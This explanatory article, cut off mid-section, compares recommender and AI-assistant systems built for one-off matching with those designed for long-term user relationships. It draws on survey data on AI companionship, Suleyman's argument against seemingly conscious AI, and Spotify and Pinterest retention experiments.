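# Long-term relationships between users and recommender or AI agent systems, compared with transactional matching

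## Two ways a system can serve its user

A recommender system is software that picks a few items to show a particular person from a collection too large for anyone to look through. Online shops use recommenders to suggest products, and video, music and news services use them to choose what comes up next. An AI assistant such as ChatGPT answers requests in ordinary conversation using a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce new text. Designers of either kind of system can treat each request as a separate job, or they can build a system that keeps track of a person and is designed to serve that person over months or years.

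In transactional matching, the system finds the item or action that best fits a single request, and its designers judge success by that one outcome. In a long-term relationship, the user and the system interact repeatedly, the system retains what it learned about the user, and the behaviour of both depends on their shared history. Social psychologists describe relationships between people in a similar way. Bickmore and Picard, in *Establishing and Maintaining Long-Term Human-Computer Relationships* (2005), take from psychology the idea that two partners have a relationship when a change in one produces a change in the other, and they stress that partners build it gradually over many interactions.

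A hypothetical user, Ruth, wants to learn the guitar and types "beginner guitar" into a shop's search box. A matching system ranks the shop's stock, Ruth buys an acoustic guitar, and the system's job is done. By the usual measure, a sale without a return, the system did well even if Ruth never plays the guitar.

A relationship system treats the same two words as the start of a project. It still helps Ruth choose a guitar, but it also records that she wants to play, suggests first lessons, and asks after two weeks how her chord changes are going. When she stops practicing in week six, it messages her and suggests an easier song. By winter she is telling it about a bad week at work and a quarrel with her sister, because she has come to like talking to it.

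It is not obvious which system served Ruth better. She may now play the guitar when she otherwise never would have. Or she may chat more than she plays, pay a monthly fee to chat, and have stopped calling her sister.

This contrast existed between shops and their customers long before software. Bickmore and Picard cite surveys of 1,200 people by Barbara Gutek and colleagues, who distinguished one-off service encounters from service relationships, in which the customer expects to see the same person again. Customers in service relationships reported more trust in the provider and were more willing to recommend them. Customers reported less trust when they expected to return to the same firm but not to the same person, which Gutek's group called a pseudorelationship. The surveys can't establish whether the relationship increases trust, because people also return to a hairdresser they already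 trust.

### How a recommender works

The guitar shop's recommender uses a log of who viewed, bought, rated or returned which items, and when, to estimate how well each guitar would suit Ruth. It can compare items, giving small-bodied acoustics high scores because she has looked at other small-bodied acoustics (content-based recommendation). It can also compare customers, giving a guitar a high score because people with histories like hers mostly bought it (collaborative filtering). Hybrid systems do both. The software then ranks the guitars by score and shows Ruth the top ones.

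Sun (2026), in *A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents*, puts the task into one line. In a slightly simpler notation than Sun's, the system computes, for a user $u$ at time $t$,

$$f\big(u,\ t,\ H_t,\ s(C_t)\big) = L_{u,t}$$

Here $f$ is the scoring and sorting method the engineers have chosen, $H_t$ is the log of interactions between all users and items up to time $t$, and $C_t$ is the set of items available then. The function $s$ narrows those items down using conditions that may come from the user, such as being in stock and under a certain price, or from the user's history, such as a habit of buying new strings every three months. $L_{u,t}$ is the ranked list. Sun includes the time stamp because many researchers ignore chronology when they test recommenders, which lets future information leak into the prediction.

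The formula has no term for what Ruth does with the guitar after it is recommended. Unless someone adds another measure, a guitar she plays every day and one she never touches count as equally good recommendations. Sun points out that interaction logs also leave out why people interacted with an item, so the shop's record of Ruth buying an acoustic guitar doesn't show that she wants to play it.

Recommenders also differ in purpose. Sun calls a recommender *transaction-oriented* when its main goal is to prompt an action such as a purchase, a booking or a subscription. Its engineers tune it for revenue and conversion, the share of visitors who buy. A *content-oriented* recommender offers items to consume immediately, such as short videos, music or news. Its engineers tune it for clicks, watch time and retention, the share of users still active after a given time. Sun grants that the distinction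 is not always clear.

The guitar shop is transaction-oriented, and the video platform where Ruth looks for lessons is content-oriented. The platform's owners want her back tomorrow, but that doesn't make it a relationship system. It can bring her back every evening with videos of other people playing the guitar, even if she never learns to play herself.

Sun uses the split to work out what people can delegate to software. An agent can buy things for people, because they want the outcome of the purchase, but it can't watch things for them, because they want the viewing itself. Learning an instrument involves both kinds of activity. Ruth can let an agent choose her guitar, but she has to practise herself, and most of the reward for practising comes months later.

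### What a language-model assistant adds

Conversation lets Ruth supply what the shop's log lacks. She can explain that she wants to accompany her own singing and has small hands, and the assistant can ask what she likes to sing. The assistant needs memory across sessions to use any of this next month. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, describe the memory they built for Lita, a companion program that nine of their colleagues used on Slack for about a month. Lita kept the last 20 turns of conversation and up to 100 facts about each user. It also kept guesses about each user's habits, each with a confidence score, and a first-person account of how Lita was changing.

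Lita could also start conversations. Every three minutes, a loop generated a possible remark for each user, and a second call to the language model decided whether to send it, with instructions to refuse when in doubt. A message that follows up on something the user mentioned last week is a different kind of interruption from a conventional recommender's notification.

Finally, an assistant can act for its user. Sun's examples are ChatGPT Agent Mode, Claude Cowork and OpenClaw, which can use websites as a person would or exchange data directly with platforms that allow it. One assistant could therefore find Ruth a guitar, book her a teacher and write to her on a Sunday when she has skipped a week.

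### Three meanings of "long-term"

The phrase "long-term" covers three separate things: a longer optimisation horizon, a stored history and a social bond.

The optimisation horizon is the stretch of time over which designers count results when they train or tune a system. Write $r_0$ for the value of today's outcome, $r_1$ for the next one, and so on. A matching system maximises $r_0$. A system with a longer horizon maximises a sum such as

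$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later outcomes weigh. At $\gamma = 0$ only today's sale counts. A stored history is information about one person that the system keeps from one session for use in the next. A social bond is the user's sense of attachment to the system or of being in its company.

A system can have any of these without the other two. Suppose the shop finds that beginners who start on nylon strings are more often still playing a year later, and moves nylon-string guitars up the list for every beginner, including new customers. The system's horizon is now a year, but it doesn't need any information about Ruth, and she doesn't have to feel anything for it. A bond can also exist alone. Bickmore and Picard remark that people claim to have relationships with their cars, and an ordinary car keeps no history of its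 driver.

Lita had a history with its users but very little bond. Its nine users rated its recall of earlier conversations at 67% of the scale's range, but rated both "felt that Lita understood me" and "would miss talking to Lita" at 24%. Six of them described Lita as someone they did not really know yet. The users were all colleagues of the people who built the program, so their ratings are a poor basis for any general estimate, but they show that a system can have a history with its users and little bond. The history was also less complete than the users could tell. Ikeda and Ishikawa checked the code and found that two of the three memory layers had never accumulated anything, because the merging step split text at spaces and the Japanese entries had none.

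A far larger experiment, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), separated the effects of history and social behaviour. In it, 2,028 UK adults talked to a language model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned whether the model had access to a participant's earlier chats, and independently varied how far it showed relationship-seeking behaviour, which means inviting a social bond by expressing feelings, disclosing things about itself or taking an interest in the user's life. Access to earlier chats made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful people found the model. Relationship-seeking models scored 7.4 points higher out of 100 for engagingness and 5.4 points higher for likeability than models that kept their distance,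 but no higher for helpfulness. Memory may still be useful in other kinds of conversation. These participants talked about personal matters or UK policy, whereas Ruth has a project, and a record of which chords she can already play would save her time.

### From relational agents to general assistants

In the 2000s researchers began to build relational agents, which Bickmore and Picard define as programs or devices designed to form lasting social and emotional relationships with their users. They tested one as an exercise coach in a month-long study. Earlier experiments had shown that people like a computer more when it flatters them or jokes with them, but those experiments were short. As a warning, Bickmore and Picard cite Clippit, the cartoon paperclip in Microsoft Office. They reason that it must have done well in short trials to reach the market, yet many users came to be outraged by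 it after repeated contact.

Microsoft's chatbot XiaoIce later brought long-term engagement to a mass public. Replika, an app sold as a companion, followed. Ikeda and Ishikawa cite studies in which users' relationships with Replika deepened through self-disclosure (sharing personal things), much as human relationships do. Here, an AI companion is any conversational system that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support, whether or not a company sold it for that purpose. Today people mostly use general assistants in this way. When Kirk and colleagues asked their participants about such use before the experiment, 68% of those who had used AI for companionship had turned to general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used a product designed for it.

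### How many people use AI for company

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for companionship or emotional support run from 4% to 33%, mostly because surveys ask about different things. The lowest comes from a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, which found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter did so daily (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, *Americans and AI 2026*, 2026). A chart from the same survey shows that 4% of all adults used them for companionship and 10% for emotional support or advice (Pew Research Center, *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots*, 2026). Among adults under 30, one in five used them for emotional support (Pew Research Center, *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support*, 2026).

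Three months later, Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) put "AI companion users" at 27% of American adults who use the internet. Most of the gap between this figure and Pew's 4% comes from Elon's definition, which counted anyone who had used a language model in the past six months for at least one of seven purposes, including amusing oneself. Of this group, 66% had used AI for entertainment, 20% when lonely and 9% for romantic chat (Rainie and Husser 2026, tables). Those who had used it when lonely make up a little over 5% of internet-using adults, which is not far from Pew's figure.

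The share of users who call their AI a friend also depends on how the question is asked. When asked directly, 31% of Elon's companion users said they considered their AI a friend. When the same people had to choose among three descriptions, 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, and 45% called it just a tool.

In Kirk and colleagues' British sample, 33% of adults had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Young people report more use. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, describes a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, of whom 68% had asked AI for advice and 33% had used it as a companion. Almost half of the Australians who had an AI companion rated the relationship as high quality, compared with 12%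 of the Poles. Regular use of AI for company is still a minority habit among adults, below 10% on the narrower definitions, although 4% of American adults is roughly ten million people.

### Five views

Advocates of matching hold that a system should meet the request and let the user go, and they expect agents that buy on a user's behalf to strengthen their case. Advocates of companion recommenders want systems designed and trained to reflect what users value, so that people become more knowledgeable, healthier and happier. *Towards Companion Recommendation Systems*, by Christakopoulou, Wang and colleagues, takes this position. Defenders of AI companions go further and argue that the bond itself is worth having, because it gives comfort and because people accept help more readily from someone they trust. Critics of the industry reply that a company that earns money from attachment will encourage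 it, regardless of its effect on the user. A fifth group would allow the relationship only if the system's operator owed the user duties of loyalty and care, much as a doctor or lawyer does.

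## The case for matching each request and letting the user go

Someone who needs a printer cartridge wants one that fits, soon and at a fair price. Scrolling through cartridges wastes their time, and a follow-up message two weeks later would be a nuisance. Advocates of matching base their case on purchases and bookings like this one. The value lies in the result, so a system should reach it with as little interaction as possible. Success is also easy to check, because the cartridge either fits the printer or doesn't. The system shouldn't aim for retention, since the customer has no reason to come back until the ink runs out.

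Today's online shops do poorly by this standard. Ou, Wu and colleagues (2026) complain in *Deep Research for Recommender Systems* that a recommender ranks the items but leaves the customer to open the listings, compare the details and work out which to buy, which is most tiresome when the goods are expensive. They want software to do the comparing and give the customer a written report. Their evidence is their own experience as shoppers, though most people who have bought a washing machine online will find the complaint convincing.

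### Sun's three parties

Sun goes further and lets software do the buying as well. Sun's model has three parties: a person, a user agent (software that acts for one user across many platforms) and the platforms. The person wants something they have only partly put into words. The agent works towards a version of it that software can check. The platforms' owners want sales and revenue.

Suppose Ruth, the guitar learner, needs a laptop to carry to work. She tells her agent she wants a light one with a long battery life, for less than $1,000. The agent turns this into constraints, borrowed here from Sun's examples: the laptop must weigh under 1.2 kg, last at least 16 hours on battery, come from one of her preferred brands (A, B or C) and cost under $1,000. Among the laptops that meet these constraints, it will choose the one with the longest battery life.

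The agent sends this goal, $g$, to three shops, X, Y and Z. Each shop ranks its own stock and returns a list, $L_X$, $L_Y$ or $L_Z$. The agent then makes a single list of its own:

$$\tilde{L} = f_a\big(L_X,\ L_Y,\ L_Z,\ g,\ h\big)$$

Here $f_a$ is the agent's method of combining and re-ranking the offers, and $h$ is its record of what Ruth has done on all three platforms. The offers below are invented.

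| Shop and position | Laptop | Weight | Listed battery life | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, first | A1 | 1.15 kg | 17 h | $990 |
| X, second | D1 | 1.05 kg | 20 h | $940 |
| X, third | B1 | 1.18 kg | 18 h | $960 |
| Y, first | C1 | 1.45 kg | 22 h | $970 |
| Y, second | B1 | 1.18 kg | 18 h | $899 |
| Y, third | C2 | 1.10 kg | 14 h | $790 |
| Z, first | A1 | 1.15 kg | 21 h | $950 |
| Z, second | B1 | 1.18 kg | 18 h | $1,020 |
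| Z, third | C3 | 1.19 kg | 19 h | $1,080 |

Five of the nine offers fail. D1 is the wrong brand, C1 is too heavy, C2 has too little battery life, and shop Z charges too much for B1 and C3. Of the remaining four, shop Z's A1 has the longest listed battery life, at 21 hours, but shop X lists the same laptop at 17. The agent checks the manufacturer's specification and finds that 17 is correct. That makes B1 the best laptop, and the agent buys it from shop Y for $899, although no shop had ranked it first.

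Ruth has saved an evening and avoided a lot of sales pressure. Sun notes that platforms use visual layout, cognitive biases and artificial scarcity, such as offers that expire in an hour, to get people to buy. Little of this works on software that reads a table of specifications. Advertising is also much less effective, because a sponsored listing depends on a person seeing it.

However, Sun expects some sellers to doctor product data so that it passes an agent's checks, as shop Z may have done with its 21 hours. Platforms may also try to use the constraints to infer things about the customer. For example, a shop that receives "under $1,000" learns roughly what Ruth will pay. Platforms could also refuse to give agents direct access to their data. The scheme also assumes that the agent works only for Ruth.

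Sun argues for delegation but does not argue against lasting relationships. The agent in the model keeps a fuller history of Ruth than any single shop could, because it sees what she buys and returns everywhere. Sun acknowledges that this creates serious privacy risks and leaves them for others to address. The agent needs that history only to complete the next purchase well, so a defender of matching can accept the history and still reject the social bond.

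### Which decisions people can hand over

An agent that can buy someone a laptop may not be able to choose their wedding dress. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman et al., 2026) places decisions on a spectrum of delegation according to whether the person can state their preferences in advance, whether software can check the outcome against objective criteria, and how serious or hard to reverse a mistake would be.

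An agent can reorder the usual printer paper without supervision, and booking a nonstop return flight for under $500 is almost as easy to delegate. Planning a honeymoon in Japan and choosing a dress for a summer wedding are at the other extreme. People work out what they want from a honeymoon partly by looking at the possibilities, and no specification can establish that a dress feels right. Low stakes alone don't make a decision delegable. A bad choice of film wastes one evening, but Abdollahpouri and colleagues still leave that choice to the person, because only the person can tell whether the film was any good. For decisions between the two extremes, the agent draws up a shortlist and the person chooses from it.

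These placements are the researchers' own judgements, and not all of them follow from the stated rule. A family health-insurance plan and a morning briefing on AI policy get the same middling scores for how well people can state their preferences and how well software can check the result. The stakes are much higher for the insurance, so an agent should have less freedom with it, yet Abdollahpouri and colleagues rate it as more delegable than the briefing.

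Their proposal for judging delegated tasks is more useful to the case for matching. They would measure whether the purchase met the user's budget, deadline and other requirements, instead of counting clicks and time spent. They would also measure regret, meaning how far the chosen item falls short of the best one available. If Ruth's agent had bought A1, the regret would have been one hour of battery life. Where the user makes the final choice, they would record how often the user overrides the agent and how long the decision takes. Nobody can calculate regret this way for a conversation about a quarrel with a sister.

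### When the request is vague

The laptop purchase went well because Ruth said what she wanted. Sun's example of a worse request is "Buy a reliable laptop for work". An agent with no other information may pick the cheapest machine with decent reviews and overlook weight, looks and brand, which the user didn't mention. It would have followed its instructions perfectly but optimised the wrong proxy for what the user wants. From the nine offers above, it could well choose C2 at $790, which has two hours less battery life than Ruth needs.

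The main objection to matching is that a single request is usually incomplete, and someone who had known Ruth for a year could have filled in the rest.

Defenders of matching reply that the agent should ask the user. *Recommender Systems Should Now Be Designed Towards Agents* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) treats asking a question as one of the actions an agent can take, to be ranked with the others. In the paper's example, an office agent ordering a replacement laptop charger finds several that look alike. It can open the most promising listing, check that charger against the employee's laptop model, open a second listing to compare, or ask whether a travel charger would do if the right one is out of stock. Because its computing time is limited, the agent examines only the first few options on its list. If the question ranks too low, the agent never considers asking it and may order something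 the employee can't use.

Every question takes some of the time that delegation should save. A simple rule describes the trade-off: the agent should ask when

$$p \times b > c$$

where $p$ is the chance that the answer changes the choice, $b$ is what the better choice is worth to the user, and $c$ is the cost of answering. Suppose there is a 30% chance that asking about weight would change which laptop the agent buys, and that avoiding the wrong laptop is worth $150 to Ruth. The question is then worth $45, far more than half a minute of her time. If a question about printer paper has a 2% chance of changing the choice, and the better paper is worth $5 more to her, it is worth ten cents, and the agent should simply order the paper.

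Real agents have to guess $p$ and $b$, and research on conversational recommenders is a poor basis for those guesses. Sun points out that researchers have relied heavily on simulated shoppers and on paid workers playing a part. The simulations assume a user with fixed preferences who expresses them clearly. Real users change their minds, answer vaguely or give up halfway, so a dialogue that looks short and painless in a simulation may be neither in a shop. Sun leaves open how few questions an agent needs to ask.

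A system that forgets everything also has to ask again next time. Ruth would have to explain her commute when she buys the laptop, when she buys a bag for it, and when she replaces it. This is a good argument for memory, and Sun accepts it. In Sun's view, the agent should infer what it can from past purchases, then show Ruth its list of constraints so that she can correct them before it contacts any shop. But this is a weak argument for anything more than memory, because the agent can remember that she travels by train without being her friend.

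Questions help less when Ruth hasn't yet formed a preference. If she has never owned a light laptop, she may not know how much she would pay to save 300 grams. RecPilot, the report-writing system from Ou and colleagues, partly addresses this. It divides a shopper's interests into several aspects, ranks the items separately for each, and then merges the rankings. Ruth might see which laptops rank highest on weight and which on price, and discover from the comparison what she cares about. But she would have to read the report, and RecPilot needs a record of her past behaviour to write it.

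### Why a high matching score says little about satisfaction

Ou and colleagues report that RecPilot improves Recall@5 by up to 52%. Researchers usually calculate such scores offline, by hiding part of an old log of user behaviour and testing whether a system can predict the hidden part. Recall@K is the share of the items a user chose that appear in the system's top K recommendations. NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, also accounts for order. In its simplest form, a chosen item at position $i$ earns $1/\log_2(i+1)$, and researchers divide the total by the score of a perfect ranking.

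Suppose an old log records that Ruth bought B1. Shop X's list ranks B1 third and shop Y's ranks it second, so both get a perfect Recall@3 of 1, and their NDCG scores are 0.5 and 0.63. As with her guitar, the log doesn't show whether Ruth was happy with her purchase, so the scores don't measure that either. Adding a better laptop that she had never come across to the top of either list would lower its score, because it would push B1 down.

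Unsurprisingly, these scores are a poor guide to how systems perform with live users. Sun, citing work by Dietmar Jannach and Michael Jugovac, writes that they correlate weakly or even negatively with users' satisfaction and with the results of live tests, in which a company gives different versions of a system to different users. The 52% gain shows that RecPilot is better at predicting what shoppers did, but not that they would be happier with its reports.

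The claim that success is easy to check therefore needs qualifying. An agent can check a laptop's weight, but much research on matching has counted reproducing a past click as success. Sun wants benchmarks that give an agent a known set of preferences, let it query a simulated platform, and grade it on whether it completes the whole task. These would be a clear improvement, but they would still mainly test how well the agent carries out a goal it has been given, whereas real shoppers don't arrive with a known set of preferences.

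### Assistants that do not pose as persons

A separate argument about the social bond would apply even if companionship made users happy. Mustafa Suleyman, chief executive of Microsoft AI, which makes the assistant Copilot, wrote in *Seemingly Conscious AI is Coming* (2025), "We must build AI for people; not to be a person." He is concerned about what he calls seemingly conscious AI, a system with no inner experience that imitates consciousness so well that people believe it is conscious.

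Suleyman thinks developers could build such a system within two or three years, mostly with existing techniques. It would need fluent language, an empathetic personality and a long, accurate memory. That memory would let it stay consistent with its earlier remarks about what it likes and how a past conversation felt, and together these remarks would amount to a claim to have experiences. If developers added apparent desires, goals of its own and the freedom to act on them, many users would conclude that it was conscious. Suleyman expects some of them to campaign for AI rights and even citizenship. He fears that this would worsen delusions and dependence, divide society further, and distract from the welfare of people and animals.

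As a remedy, he proposes that an assistant should always present itself as an AI, should not claim to feel shame, jealousy or desire, and should not play on users' empathy by saying that it suffers. He also suggests interruptions that remind people what they are talking to. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), Suleyman applied the same reasoning to Anthropic, a rival AI company. He objected that it trains its model, Claude, to embrace some human-like qualities, which makes Claude act like a colleague or friend. He also called it circular to train a model to express uncertainty about its own moral status and then treat its statements as a sign that it may have one.

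Suleyman cites a survey of 6,000 regular users as evidence that people bond readily with AI. Companionship and therapy were the most common use in that survey, which is hard to reconcile with the far lower figures in Pew's. He also says that anyone with a laptop and some cloud credits will be able to build a seemingly conscious AI. If he is right, restraint by the large companies will have only a limited effect. However, users may lose little practical help under his rules, since relationship-seeking behaviour made models no more helpful in the experiment by Kirk and colleagues.

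Critics have also questioned his motives. Suleyman later co-wrote a paper on the same risk, and a critic on the forum LessWrong, in *Microsoft AI CEO's "Seemingly Conscious AI Risk"*, complained that the paper lists Microsoft as the employer of all its authors without declaring this a conflict of interest. AI companies would face large costs if the law required them to protect the welfare of their models. But Suleyman has said that he would consider rights for AI models if he saw evidence that they were conscious, according to Landymore (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO Says He's Open to Agents Deserving Rights*.

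He also only partly agrees with those who would match each request and let the user go. In the 2025 essay he says he is "fixated on building the most useful and supportive AI companion imaginable", and he describes his aim as "personality without personhood". He thinks memory contributes to the illusion, but he also considers an assistant that remembers its user far more useful than one that doesn't. A system could follow Ruth's guitar practice for years within his rules, as long as it never told her it had missed her.

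## The case for a recommender that follows long-term goals

Christakopoulou and colleagues describe companion recommenders, which help a user pursue goals beyond the next click or purchase. These goals can take weeks, months or, as with practising the guitar, years. Their 2022 position paper describes recommendation as a collaboration between a person and an AI. The AI suggests something the person might want, and the person shows whether the suggestion was worthwhile by taking or ignoring it. They argue that designers should train the system on what users value, test it against those values, and rethink how people interact with it.

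The case for following long-term goals is strongest for activities that take more than one visit. A beginner's guitar lesson is of little use unless more lessons follow, and the right next lesson depends on how the last one went. A system that treats each visit as a new request has no basis for ranking the lesson above anything else the user might click on.

### Interest journeys

To find out how common such pursuits are, Christakopoulou, Lalama and colleagues at Google sent surveys to about 12,000 American users of an online platform (*Large Language Models for User Interest Journeys*, 2023). Two-thirds of those who replied had recently used the platform to pursue an interest or goal they valued. Of these, about eight in ten had been looking at material about that interest or goal for more than a month, and half had an interest that had lasted more than a year. Half of the respondents relied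 mainly on the search bar for these pursuits, and only 20% on the recommendation feed.

The researchers call each of these pursuits an interest journey. The term covers entertainment as well as learning, so following stand-up comedy and learning the ukulele both count. Entertainment was the most valued kind, at 50%, ahead of learning new skills at 34%.

Their software finds a user's journeys by going through the user's history one item at a time. It describes each item by a weighted set of terms, taken from sources such as the item's title and the searches that led people to it. If those terms are close enough to an existing journey, the software adds the item to that journey. Otherwise, it starts a new one. A language model then uses the titles in each group to name the journey, such as "hydroponic gardening". The groups have to be personal because a video about cooking with herbs may belong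 to one viewer's interest in Mediterranean food and another's plans for a herb garden. When the researchers shuffled two playlists together and had the software separate them, it recovered 82% of the items, compared with 29% for the better of two methods that use the same groups for everyone.

They then estimated how well the platform served these journeys. For about a hundred users, they extracted journeys from a month of history and compared them with what the platform recommended the next day. A journey counted as served if the similarity between its terms and those of the recommendations passed a threshold. The platform served 10.2% of journeys by this measure. When the software searched the platform for each journey by name and recommended the results, the share rose to 25.3%.

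The comparison favours the new method, because the software searched for a journey's name and then scored the results by their similarity to that journey. One day's feed is also a small sample of what a platform offers someone over a month. The one-in-ten figure is a rough sign that the feed neglects lasting interests. The researchers call for live tests to measure what users would gain.

*LLM-Based User Personas for Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes later live tests of a system in which a language model writes a profile of a user's interests. For each request, the system picks one established interest and one new one to guide its search for items. The system's developers report that, compared with the existing recommender, the profiles helped turn chance discoveries into lasting interests.

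### Counting the visits to come

Suppose a video platform can first show Ruth, one evening, either a clip of a famous guitarist's solo (item A) or a lesson from a beginners' course (item B). She will watch the solo with probability 0.30 and the lesson with probability 0.20, so a matching system shows her the solo.

Now suppose that the choice also affects whether she comes back. If the platform shows her solos, she returns after each visit with probability 0.5. If it shows her lessons, she returns with probability 0.7. Write $p$ for what a visit yields, here the chance that she watches, and $r$ for the chance that she returns. Today's visit yields $p$. A second visit happens with probability $r$, so it adds $rp$ to the expected total, a third adds $r^2p$, and so on:

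$$p + rp + r^2p + \dots = \frac{p}{1-r}$$

The solo is worth 0.30/0.5 = 0.60 and the lesson is worth 0.20/0.3 = 0.67. The lesson is worth less today but more over time because it leads to 3.3 expected visits instead of two. Like the discount $\gamma$ in the longer-horizon sum given earlier, the return probability reduces the weight of later visits, in this case because they may never happen.

The result is sensitive to $r$. If Ruth's chance of returning for lessons were 0.65 rather than 0.7, lessons would be worth only 0.57, and the system should show her solos instead. The formula also assumes that $p$ and $r$ stay the same from one visit to the next. Maystre, Russo and Zhao (2023) acknowledge in *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* that real users don't leave at a constant rate. In their work for Spotify, they replaced the endless sum with a plain count over 60 days.

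### Why retention is hard to learn from

To use the formula, engineers must estimate how much a single recommendation changes the chance that someone returns. Maystre and colleagues compare this to measuring the effect of one unhealthy meal on a person's lifetime health. One recommendation is a tiny part of two months of listening, and people's habits vary for many other reasons.

Credit is also hard to assign. If Ruth still listens to a podcast 60 days after finding it, the cause could be the recommendation that introduced it, later ones that reminded her of it, or a playlist she heard beforehand. A different team may run each of those features. The long-term outcome is rare, too. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) reports on Pinterest, a service where people browse and save images. Among users who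 had been active on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks, only about 4% were active on at least three days in each of the next two.

Engineers therefore use a proxy reward, a quantity they can observe soon and optimise in place of the later outcome. Medical researchers do the same when they judge a heart drug by its effect on blood pressure instead of waiting to see who has a heart attack. The method works only as long as the proxy and the outcome change together.

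### Listening habits at Spotify

Maystre and colleagues narrowed the problem by asking whether a recommendation led to a lasting habit with the recommended podcast, and ignoring everything else the listener did. Their score for a podcast the user has never heard has two parts:

$$\text{score} = \text{chance of a first listen} \times (1 + \text{expected return days})$$

The system scores each show by multiplying its clickiness, the chance that a listener tries it, by its stickiness. Stickiness is one, for the day of discovery, plus the number of days the listener is expected to return to the show within the 60-day window. A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and two expected return days scores 0.3. One with a 6% chance and nine expected return days scores 0.6, so the system recommends it, although fewer people will try it. The shows people are most likely to try are often not the ones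 they keep listening to.

The researchers first tested the score on a banner on Spotify's home screen. Over one week in twelve markets, each user received one recommendation from a small set of shows that editors had picked, and the researchers tracked listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, every method tested would have picked the same show. Among the rest, the long-term score led to fewer first listens than a system that maximised them, but it increased time spent on the recommended show by 81% and the number of days people listened to it by 32%.

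Those gains apply to a single show, and some of that listening may have replaced other podcasts. A second test better shows the overall effect. For nine weeks, the researchers used the long-term score to rank a row of suggested podcasts on the home screen, chosen from tens of thousands of shows. In the eighth week, users in the long-term group spent 1.7% more time on podcasts across the whole app. Over the first six weeks, they spent 6.2% more time on newly discovered shows, and 5.4% more of them found at least one that they listened to on three separate days for two hours in total. The gain in listening built up over many weeks, so a short test would have underestimated it.

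An earlier Spotify experiment suggests that such gains can depend on continued recommendations. *The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (2020) reports that a change to podcast recommendations increased the number of users streaming podcasts by 36% while it was running, but most of the effect faded soon after the experiment ended. The banner test is better evidence of lasting habits because it traced two months of listening back to a single recommendation.

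### Learning before the 60 days are up

Spotify's scoring system needed 60 days of data to measure whether listeners stuck with a show, so it could not judge new releases. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) addresses this delay. A bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards and learns from the results. An ordinary bandit would either wait two months for each result or use a quick substitute, such as whether people returned the next day.

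The algorithm uses each day's evidence as it arrives. It starts with data from past shows, which it uses to estimate how early listening tends to predict later listening. If many of the people who found a new show on Monday return on Tuesday and again the following week, the algorithm immediately raises its estimate of the show's 60-day total. It also tracks how uncertain each estimate is and sometimes tries a show whose estimate is mediocre but may be too low.

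In simulations with Spotify data, a bandit that relied on next-day returns kept making poor choices however long it ran. The algorithm that used each day's evidence did only slightly worse than a hypothetical one given all 60 days of data at once. Most of its advantage came from the history of past shows. Without that history, it did about as badly as an algorithm that waited for the full 60-day result.

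Spotify then ran a two-month live test with hundreds of millions of users. The control group received recommendations from the system that waited 60 days. The new version updated its estimates daily, but it ranked shows by its best guess and did not deliberately experiment. For recently released shows, discoveries per recommendation seen rose by nearly 30%, and both listening time and days of listening over the following 60 days rose by more than 50%. Across all shows in that row of the home screen, days of listening rose by 7%, while discoveries fell slightly. Spotify has since adopted the method for its podcast recommendations.

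### Deeper visits at Pinterest

At Pinterest, Wang and colleagues looked for behaviour within a single visit that predicts more frequent use later. They trained a model to predict which of the occasional users described above would become regulars, using about a thousand measures of what each had done on a given day. Its accuracy was modest. Given one user who became a regular and one who didn't, it scored the future regular higher 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

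Clicking on many pins and glancing at many topics both looked like good signs at first, but only because people who see more pins do more of everything. Once the researchers adjusted for how many pins each user had seen, both became bad signs. Saving pins and moving from one pin to related ones remained good signs.

Wang and colleagues turned these findings into three proxy rewards and tested them on the home feed. The experiments covered 1.5% of traffic and lasted three to four weeks. A successful session is a visit that includes at least one meaningful action, such as a save, a search or opening a pin for a closer look.

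| Proxy reward | What the ranking model learns from | Gains in live tests |
|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | Later actions in the same visit, such as downloads and screenshots | Successful sessions +0.36%, time in app +0.10%, weekly active users +0.1% |
| Penalty for shallow looks | Pins that a user opens and abandons almost at once, with no useful action afterwards | Successful sessions +0.16%, time in app +0.35% |
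| New interests | Actions on pins unlike those the user has engaged with before | Successful sessions +0.1%, time in app +0.15% |

Part of the gain in successful sessions follows from how Pinterest defines them, because a model trained to encourage downloads will produce more visits with downloads. The rise in weekly active users is better evidence that people came back more. In another Pinterest test, reported in *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025), a model that learned from people's return visits to their saved pins also increased the number of active users by 0.1%.

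The researchers first applied the penalty for shallow looks to any pin that a user abandoned within one second. Results for the home feed as a whole improved, but longer measurement showed that less active users were returning less often. These users often took a useful action after looking at a pin for between half a second and a second, so the penalty was discouraging pins that they found worthwhile. When the researchers lowered the limit to half a second for this group, the trend in active users became positive for everyone. If they had relied on the early averages, they would have approved a change that drove some users away.

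Wang and colleagues reason that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, longer sessions to faster returns, and faster returns to retention. The link between session length and faster returns is only a correlation. People whose sessions lasted longer than five minutes came back about two hours sooner than others, but someone planning a wedding will browse for longer and return sooner whatever the feed shows.

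### Steering towards a chosen state

Spotify and Pinterest both measure success by continued use. A recommender could instead have a destination. Schaffter, Bounekkar and Negre (2026), in *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, propose designing such systems with control theory, the mathematics that engineers use to keep an aircraft on course. In its simplest form, the user's state changes according to

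$$x(t+1) = A\,x(t) + B\,u(t)$$

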